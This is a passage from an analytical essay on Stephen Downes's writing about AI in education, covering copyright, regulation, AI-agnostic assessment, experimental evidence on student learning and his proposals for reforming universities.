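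Downes had a better case on copyright. He argued that not all open licences require attribution, and that a model learns to write "should be" instead of "be should" from thousands of authors, whom it would make no sense to credit. That argument doesn't cover a model that reproduces a distinctive passage, and Downes allowed that there are exceptions. He also thought it "a pretty hard argument to make" that AI was any more colonial than other industries under global capitalism. But he described Ross's order to leave as colonialism, writing, "It's not your field."

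Yet in a second essay, *Why Free Learning Needs Free Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that September, he accepted much of what he had just resisted. He described "a very apparent form of colonialism", in which companies extract a society's language, culture and knowledge, repackage them and sell them back. He added that publishers and universities had done this long before AI, and he had little sympathy for academics who objected only once it happened to them. His main concern was who would own AI. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was then proposing to call an AI system open if its makers released information about the training data, even if they did not release the data itself. Downes thought this would let a few companies take control of shared language and ideas and charge everyone else to use them. He argued that opponents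 of AI who appeal to copyright make that outcome more likely. He may be right about copyright, since large companies can afford licences that a community group can't. But open data alone would not remove the group's disadvantage, because it would still have to pay for the computing power to train a model.

Doug Belshaw, who writes about education and technology, agreed with all of the first essay in *AI and community communication*, especially on gatekeeping in the open education community. He concluded from the second essay that people who call AI colonialist are often complaining that they are now the ones being colonised.

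No reply from Ross to Downes appears under her post, although one commenter told her that he had rightly challenged her assumptions and that it would be fair to respond. She answered a commenter named Dan, whose case is closer to Downes's than to hers. Dan was using AI to translate an openly licensed children's book into isiXhosa. He was also working on a tool for Dagbani, which is the first language of about six million people but has fewer than a handful of books printed by publishers each year. Ross said these uses did not seem to rely on unlicensed work, "which is good", and asked how to balance them against the high costs. This disagreement is much narrower than the one in her post. It depends on how large the costs are, and neither she nor Downes had good figures.

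### Better AI and better people

Panke asked whether governments should regulate AI, or whether competition or the market would shape it. Downes answered instead that we shape AI by shaping what it learns from, which is our words, pictures and videos now and will one day include our streets, graffiti and farms. So, he said, "If we want better AI, we have to become better people." He thought students learn by example too. Rules may set boundaries and at best prevent unwanted AI, but he thought they can't create the AI we want. He also thought it would be worse to give a few people a lot of control.

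In February 2024 Downes wrote that much of the push for AI ethics aimed at regulatory capture, in which established companies get rules that protect them from competitors. In May 2025 he argued that so-called ethical AI principles express a political agenda. He developed the argument in a journal article, *On ethical AI principles* (2026), which examines nine principles, including fairness, accountability and sustainability. In his summary, such principles are too vague to apply, people disagree about them, and organisations that endorse them drop them when convenient.

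Two replies appeared in the same journal. Dron and George (2026), in *A matter of principle*, accept his underlying message but dispute what he means by a principle. By Downes's account, they see principles as starting points that help people decide and don't need to be universal. This answers his first two complaints fairly well, because a vague starting point can still be useful, but it doesn't answer the third. Monett (2026), in *On machine unintelligence and ethical principles*, also objects to his description of AI, and worries about what happens when people devalue ethics when making AI products.

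The strongest reply to Downes is that a law can bind the company that builds and sells a model without teaching the model anything. A legislature can require a company to delete pupils' data, test a product before selling it to schools, or pay for the harm it causes, and the company can comply even if nobody in it becomes more ethical. Downes tends not to distinguish such laws from lists of ethical principles. An organisation can drop an inconvenient principle, but it risks a fine or a lawsuit if it ignores a legal duty.

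Companies decide what to train models on and which answers to reward, so models don't simply absorb whatever people do. Even if everyone behaved better, a company could still train its chatbot to flatter children so that they kept using it.

Downes's proposals need laws of this kind. In the September 2024 essay he favoured taxing the industry and wanted training data to be open. Companies that profit from keeping their data closed are unlikely to open it voluntarily. His worry about regulatory capture and his reluctance to give a few people a great deal of power over AI are both reasonable. But a few companies already have that power, and he himself told Panke that each of us has agency, "but not that much".

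## 2025 and 2026: assessment, student learning and the purpose of universities

In 2025 Downes finally described what teachers might set instead of essays, which he had expected to disappear since before ChatGPT. He was responding to a report that recommended "AI-resilience", which means designing assignments so that students cannot easily hand the essential work to AI. Downes instead proposed "AI-agnosticism", in which the teacher sets a genuine task, such as building a bridge or writing a report, and judges only how well students do it. Students may use AI or hire a contractor, but they have to work out whether that will give the best result, and how they would know.

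A teacher who follows the report wants evidence that the student did the essential work herself, but Downes's approach does not require this because it judges only the quality of the result.

### Testing the river

In his interview with Panke, Downes listed eight tasks of this kind, including running an advocacy campaign, racing solar-powered vehicles, designing a video game about bees, and testing whether the local river is safe to drink from or swim in. He gave no details of the river task, but students would presumably have to find out what makes water unsafe, choose where and when to take samples, have them tested for bacteria such as *E. coli*, and compare the results with public health limits. Heavy rain can wash sewage and manure into a river, so one clean sample from a dry week would be weak evidence that the river is safe. The students would then have to tell people whether to swim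 and defend their answer.

A chatbot could help with almost all of this except filling the bottles. Downes thinks a teacher can still see whether the students made a decent effort, whether the work turned out well, and whether the teaching made any difference to what they did. The teacher can also ask, "did you use AI wisely?" A group that let a chatbot pick one convenient sampling site did not use it wisely, and its conclusion will be weaker. Using AI breaks no rule, so nobody has to police it, though inventing the readings would be fraud with or without a chatbot.

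The result shows more about what the group achieved than about what each member can do. One student may have planned the whole survey while three others carried bottles. A teacher can notice this in a class of twenty, but probably not in a course of three hundred. In the original post, Downes admitted that instructors would find such work hard to evaluate, and suggested that an AI could do it more easily because it can compare many ways of doing the task. But he told Panke that instructors can evaluate all eight of his examples. Perhaps he wants teachers to watch the process and AI to compare the results, but he doesn't say so, and he gives no evidence that AI judges open-ended projects well.

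In another post Downes suggested that students and teachers negotiate both the use of AI and the design of assignments, on the understanding that students get no credit for work the AI performed. This approach isn't AI-agnostic, because a teacher has to know what the AI did to withhold credit for it. AI-agnostic assessment was supposed to remove the need to know that.

### Writing and thinking

Panke raised the main objection with Downes by citing Rick West, a researcher she had interviewed earlier, who says he learns by writing. Teachers assign essays because writing makes students think. If AI writes the essay, the student may not do that thinking.

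Downes replied that this "matters less than we think". By the time he writes an article he has already done his thinking, much of it while talking, and he writes from beginning to end with little revision. Other people think in pictures, music or structures. He told a story about Seymour Papert, the mathematician and pioneer of computers in education, who was discussing how to model the traffic at an intersection in Vietnam just before a vehicle struck him there. Downes said people have to think a lot to learn to think, but they don't have to do it by writing. When Panke asked whether outsourcing production would still hurt her ability to mull things over, he called it "not a bad argument" but disagreed. He said academia favours people who think well when they have to produce something by a deadline, and weeds out the rest.

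Downes is probably right that essays suit some students better than others. But his reply only supports replacing the essay with a conversation, a drawing or a model, in which the student still does the thinking, rather than letting a chatbot write the essay while the student does nothing else. His own case is also unusual, because someone who has written tens of thousands of posts can compose in his head, while a first-year student may not notice a flaw in her argument until she tries to write it out.

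Jon Dron, one of the critics of Downes's paper on ethical principles, wrote that when people hand work to AI we should call it "cognitive redistribution" rather than cognitive offloading, since people have always thought with the help of tools and other people. Downes (2026) agreed in a September comment on Dron's *Some things I have learned about generative AI*. The term fits connectivism well, but whether a redistribution is good for a student depends on which part of the work she still does herself. A similar question came up in Downes's 2023 exchange with Jennifer Moore about lost skills.

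A month later he conceded part of the objection. In *What's Good In Higher Education?* (2026), an essay on Half an Hour, he wrote that students might not learn what their teachers intend, and called this "a real danger when they're assisted by AI". If that happens, he said, both they and the public have wasted their money. This warning is far from calling AI use irrelevant, but he was arguing that universities spend money badly, and he didn't conclude that students should use less AI.

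### What the experiments found

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford gathered the best available evidence on this danger for the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published on 10 November. Their repository held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026, but they counted only 52 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect, most of them experiments with random assignment.

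AI seemed more likely to help students learn when they used it to understand new material than when it produced work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI and then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, students on an online mathematics platform spent less time after ChatGPT's release on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they did relatively worse on the kind that was easy to paste.

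The study closest to the dispute about essays is by Contractor and Reyes, who asked 211 American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Some had access to AI and the others used traditional resources. The AI group knew more about the topic both straight afterwards and a week later, which supports Downes's position. But students who used AI mainly to draft their essays wrote better ones only while they had access to it, and their advantage disappeared when they later wrote without help. This comparison was exploratory, and these students may already have differed from the rest. Losing their advantage also doesn't mean they fell behind the others. The result does show that a good essay written with AI is poor evidence of how well the student writes without it.

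Teachers also can't solve the problem simply by having the AI withhold answers. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, American college students who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. This fits the research on worked examples, which Downes tends to dismiss along with the rest of cognitive load theory.

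In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, her Education Week report on the review, Schwartz (2026) stressed that even the promising uses came with caveats. Most of the student studies took place in higher education, many of the papers had not been peer reviewed, and the longest follow-ups to show lasting gains came about a week after the lesson. The studies also measured learning mainly with tests, essays and programming tasks, so they provide little evidence about projects like the river survey. Downes could add that a test without AI measures an ability students may never need. Whether they will need it is the more important disagreement, and his own account of what universities are for gives a reason to think some of them will.

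### Rival proposals

In October 2026 Alex Usher, a Canadian higher-education consultant, wrote in *The AI Challenge is Coming into Focus* that AI had put universities and colleges close to "mortal danger". He argued that if nobody trusts assessment, nobody trusts degrees, and it is hard to see why anyone would keep supporting the institutions that award them. Usher thought that handwritten and oral exams would not scale, and suggested an assessment at the end of the programme. Downes (2026) agreed about the danger but called the suggested remedy "literally a non-starter". He sees no way to rescue assessment, and thinks universities will have to offer people something else of value.

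This explains why he was so impatient with proposals to repair it. In August, Mahmut Özer and two colleagues had recommended in *Human Agency and Epistemic Authority Under Generative Artificial Intelligence* that students use whatever they like while preparing, but produce their final work at school under a teacher's supervision. Downes (2026) objected to the "sheer impracticality" of this, because the need for people to scrutinise students' work in person has always limited how many students education can reach. That is true of oral exams and of watching somebody build a bridge, but much less so of a written exam, where one person can watch a hundred students at once. A better objection might have been that very little genuine work can be done in three hours at a desk.

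David Wiley defines a learning outcome as a performance, the criteria for judging it and the conditions under which the student performs, so the condition "without using generative AI" is part of what the student is learning to do rather than a rule against cheating. Downes (2026) replied to Wiley's *Put First Things First to Address AI Cheating* that students whose own objective is to get a degree would have no more reason to respect this condition than an earlier generation had to stay off the internet and use the library.

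Downes is right that motive affects how students use AI. A woman learning French to talk to her in-laws will put the translation app away without being told, while a student who needs three more credits may not. But in the same comment he accepts that whether students should use AI depends on the learning objective. If so, teachers sometimes have to care how students did the task, and AI-agnostic assessment can't be the general rule.

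In November, in *Rethinking the Thesis in the Age of AI*, Alexandra Mihai considered what to do about students who use AI to write their theses. Downes (2026) thought she had overlooked the obvious change, which was to stop requiring theses. This goes further than his own principle demands. A thesis can be a long investigation of a question nobody has answered, which makes it more like the river survey than the quiz about David Copperfield's coat. A teacher who didn't mind how students produced their theses could still set them. Perhaps Downes objects only to making everybody write one, but he doesn't say in his short comment.

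Downes (2026) called Doug Belshaw's case for changing university assessment "a good argument, to my mind". *Universities have found the right levers on AI and assessment* (Belshaw, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Reading in which researchers submitted AI-written work in five undergraduate modules without telling the markers. The markers missed 94% of it, and it scored on average half a grade boundary higher than real students' work. Belshaw concluded that unsupervised written assignments no longer work as a form of assessment, even if no particular student cheats. He wants universities to assess students themselves instead of the work they submit, for example in oral exams, and said AI could lower the cost. Downes also passed on Belshaw's warning that a privileged few might get human examiners while AI examined everyone else.

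Surprisingly, Downes liked this proposal, even though AI-agnostic assessment judges what people produce and Belshaw wants to stop doing that. Three days later, commenting on *Who should decide what AI does in the lecture hall?* by Mike Bond and Baba Sheba, Downes (2026) asked why anyone should want to find out what students understand, and why we believe their reasoning reveals it. He suggested looking instead at what students recognise. On 4 December, in a comment on Sarah Reading's *November HE AI community meetup*, Downes (2026) added that skilled performance rests on habit and on knowledge people can't put into words. He said that students who are made to explain afterwards how they did something will produce a tidy story that rarely matches what happened.

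In an ordinary oral exam, students are asked for this kind of story. But an examiner could show the river group someone else's readings, all taken during a dry week, and see whether they notice the problem. That would test recognition, which is what Downes means by knowing, and it would be hard to fake. Downes hasn't proposed such a test, though it would reconcile most of what he wrote that week.

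Downes (2026) proposed a more radical long-term answer of his own on 14 September, commenting on Heléna Stakounis's *Evaluation or AI-valuation*. He argued that once AI can look at a person's work in its full complexity, we can skip grades and use it to offer jobs, placements or rewards directly. This extends his May 2022 prediction by having AI examine the work. Grades are crude, but students can see them and appeal against them, whereas a student whom the software passed over after reading ten years of her work might never learn why. Downes objected in 2023 that students had to disprove an AI detector's verdict, and that objection applies here with more at stake.

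### AI tutors and corporate models

Downes is sceptical of some of what is sold to schools as AI. In October 2026 Mia Travers-Hayward wrote *A generation of non-thinkers* for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute, arguing that AI tutors cannot replace the care of a human teacher. Downes (2026) replied that it is "*way* too early" to say what AI can or cannot do in education. He also called AI tutors a fantasy based on direct instruction, in which someone who knows the material explains it step by step, and said education would not develop that way. He wrote that people will still need care, but that whether they will need to get it from teachers is "debatable".

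We can't be sure how education will develop if it is too early to say what AI can't do in it. Downes had made his point about care before, though, when he told Panke that caring is a skill distinct from much of what teachers, nurses and doctors do. One experiment in the Stanford review slightly supports Travers-Hayward's view. Secondary teachers in Türkiye received an AI tool and used it mostly to generate teaching materials, which they barely revised. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. The experiment doesn't show why, and it didn't test AI tutors working without teachers.

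On 16 September Downes published the results of a small poll about what he should work on next. AI for learning came first with 25 votes, while CList, his own learning program, got nine. In Half Hour's *Survey Results* (2026) he said he wanted to counter both the broad scepticism about AI he sees in many education blogs and the emphasis on large corporate models. "After all, AI is nothing but data + math + algorithms," he wrote. "I think we can handle that."

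These two aims belong together, because readers who dislike a few companies' control over AI may otherwise conclude that they dislike AI itself. Downes offers CList as the alternative and considers it the only viable route to human-centred learning in an age of AI, yet he relies on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to build it. This can be consistent, since people can use a company's tools to build something that later runs without them. But so far his practice supports the first aim much better than the second.

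### What universities would be for

Downes argues that classes, assignments and credentials are the least valuable things about universities. In his October essay on higher education, he lists what he would keep. Universities have equipment and facilities nobody could afford alone, such as electron microscopes and, at Calgary, a speed skating oval. They also bring together people with the same interests, and he says his real education happened during five years at the student newspaper. Under his plan, professors would no longer teach classes or mark work. They would spend most of their time on research, give lectures on request, and stand at the top of a pyramid of mentors in which advanced students help newer ones.

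Downes thinks elite universities mainly sell access to a network of peers who recommend one another for jobs, and he wants every student to have such a network. He would also pay students to attend. He says the money for this is already in the system and mostly wasted, but he gives no figures, and a government that now charges fees would have to replace that income as well as pay the students. If everyone belonged to a good network, membership would no longer put anyone ahead, as Downes intends, but graduates of elite universities would still know the people who currently do the hiring.

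A week later, in Half Hour's *Collective Learning* (2026), he proposed judging teams instead of individuals. He took the idea from the Canadian Forces, which review exercises to find ways to make the team more capable, and from air crash investigators, who look for failures across the whole system without assigning individual blame. Students would take different roles in projects worth doing for their own sake, and teachers would act partly as community organisers. He would drop both grades and the personalised learning he had already criticised. Students would choose tools that "help the student get the job done", regardless of the tools' supposed effects on their minds. In Half Hour's *Non-Cartesian Learning* (2026), he also questioned dividing learning into subjects and scoring separate tasks. The river survey fits this approach because it combines biology, statistics and local politics.

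His two models depend more on judging individuals than he allows. Armies train and test soldiers individually before they exercise together. Investigators can ignore blame partly because every airline pilot has passed individual tests and must keep passing them. A good team can cover for a weak member, as he says, but passengers want to know that the pilot landing the plane is competent.

Downes himself gives the best reason to care about this. The last item on his list for universities is independence, and he says a world of AI needs people who can examine an AI's work for themselves and judge whether it is any good. He adds that this requires knowledge, expertise and experience, which society will have to pay for. Such people need their own knowledge when the AI is wrong, so a test without AI measures something that matters, at least for them. If a team completes a job successfully with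 AI's help, judging its work won't show whether the team includes such a person.
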